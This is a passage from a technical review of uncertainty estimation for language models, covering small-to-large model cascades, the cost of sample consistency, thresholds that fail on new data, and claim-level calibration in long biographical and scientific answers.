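Five samples were enough. AUROC for the small model's errors was 0.791 with three samples, 0.865 with five and 0.862 with ten. With five samples and 55 per cent of problems passed to the large model, the system cost 11.6 units and had an accuracy of 52.0 per cent, compared with 12 units and 48.4 per cent for the large model alone.

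This saving is small, and the real one may be smaller. Pishehvar and colleagues chose the best share to pass on using the same 250 problems on which they report accuracy. Their formula also leaves out the entailment model, which has to compare up to 45 pairs for ten answers. On the other hand, a server can often produce several samples together more efficiently than separately, so the actual saving would have to be measured.

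The lookup table uses many fewer units per question, at 6.8, but building it took 3,300 units. Including those, after about 635 questions it has used fewer units in total than always using the large model would.

Each test that removes a signal from a combined score should also report how much compute that signal takes. A small gain can justify including token entropy, which takes almost no extra compute, but sample consistency multiplies the compute for every question, including those the system would have answered correctly anyway.

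### Thresholds that fail on new data

A score can rank answers equally well on two datasets and still need a different threshold on each. Suppose a threshold accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the system accepts 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 7.7 per cent of accepted answers are wrong. If the model answers only 50 of 100 harder questions correctly, the system accepts 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones. The error rate among accepted answers rises to 25 per cent, although the threshold and the AUROC are the same.

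Default thresholds are riskier still. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the lookup table correctly decided whether to pass a problem on in 73 per cent of GSM8K cases. Never passing any on would have been correct in 80 per cent, because passing one on helps in only one case in five.

A combined score can fail when tasks are mixed, as a hybrid score did in the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues. The hybrid combines a token-probability score with a measure of how far the input lies from the training data. It did well on each of the question sets, including the long solutions in GSM8K. But when they pooled question answering, translation and summarisation and sorted the outputs by length, its rejection ratio fell from 0.63 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.02 for those of 25 to 85 characters. The probability of the answer alone still scored 0.57 at that longer length. The hybrid may work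 poorly on translation and summarisation, or its values may not be comparable between tasks. In either case, one threshold for all three tasks would work badly.

It is safest to set the threshold using marked answers from the population where the system will run. A hundred accepted answers may be too few. If 5 of them are wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent, so the result doesn't establish that the rate is below 10 per cent.

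### Calibration in long answers

A biography may contain twenty true statements and five false ones, so a single right-or-wrong label doesn't suit it. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) therefore scored each claim separately in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. They tested five models on 500 biographies and on 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. A language model split the answers into claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia.

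A simple score did about as well as any more complex one. For each claim, it averages the probability that each of ten other answers to the same prompt entails the claim. Its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.79 on the biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on the other prompts. Methods that build a network of claims and answers were better by at most 0.01, but they must split all the samples into claims and make about three times as many comparisons.

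Calibration was worse than ranking. Most methods rarely got an ECE below 0.1, and for three network methods it was always above 0.6. PageRank, one of the three, is poorly calibrated because its values sum to one over the whole network. With dozens of claims, each gets a value of about 0.01, while roughly 70 per cent of the claims are right. Rescaling on a fitting set would fix most of this without changing the ranking much.

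Multiplying confidences causes a similar collapse. Claim-conditioned probability gives each token a confidence based on how many of its likely alternatives would keep the meaning, then multiplies these confidences over the answer. Even if every token has a confidence of 0.99, a 500-token answer scores 0.007. Müller and colleagues found that the method's scores collapsed in this way and had no meaningful relation to correctness.

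A low ECE can also mislead when nearly every answer gets the same confidence. In another example from Müller and colleagues, a score with no visible relation to correctness had a lower ECE than a score that clearly followed it. They therefore recommend always plotting accuracy against confidence as well.

A hundred biographies may contain 2,500 claims, but claims from one biography tend to be right or wrong together, for example if the model has confused two people with the same name. A bootstrap confidence interval should therefore resample whole biographies, because treating the claims as independent would make the interval too narrow.

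Removing the claims with low scores can improve an answer. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72 to about 90 per cent. Out of every 100 claims, this keeps about 45 true and 5 false, and discards about 27 true and 23 false. More than a third of the true claims are lost, which the accuracy figure doesn't measure.

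When the claim scores were averaged to score the whole answer, the best method depended on the subject. On the biographies, two network measures had the highest correlations with the share of true claims, up to 0.74. On the science and geography prompts, these measures were rarely competitive, and the best correlation for any model was 0.62. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that averaging may have compounded the noise in weaker claim scores. A researcher who tested only biographies would have chosen a method that did poorly on the other prompts, even though the models, the grader and the procedure were the same.
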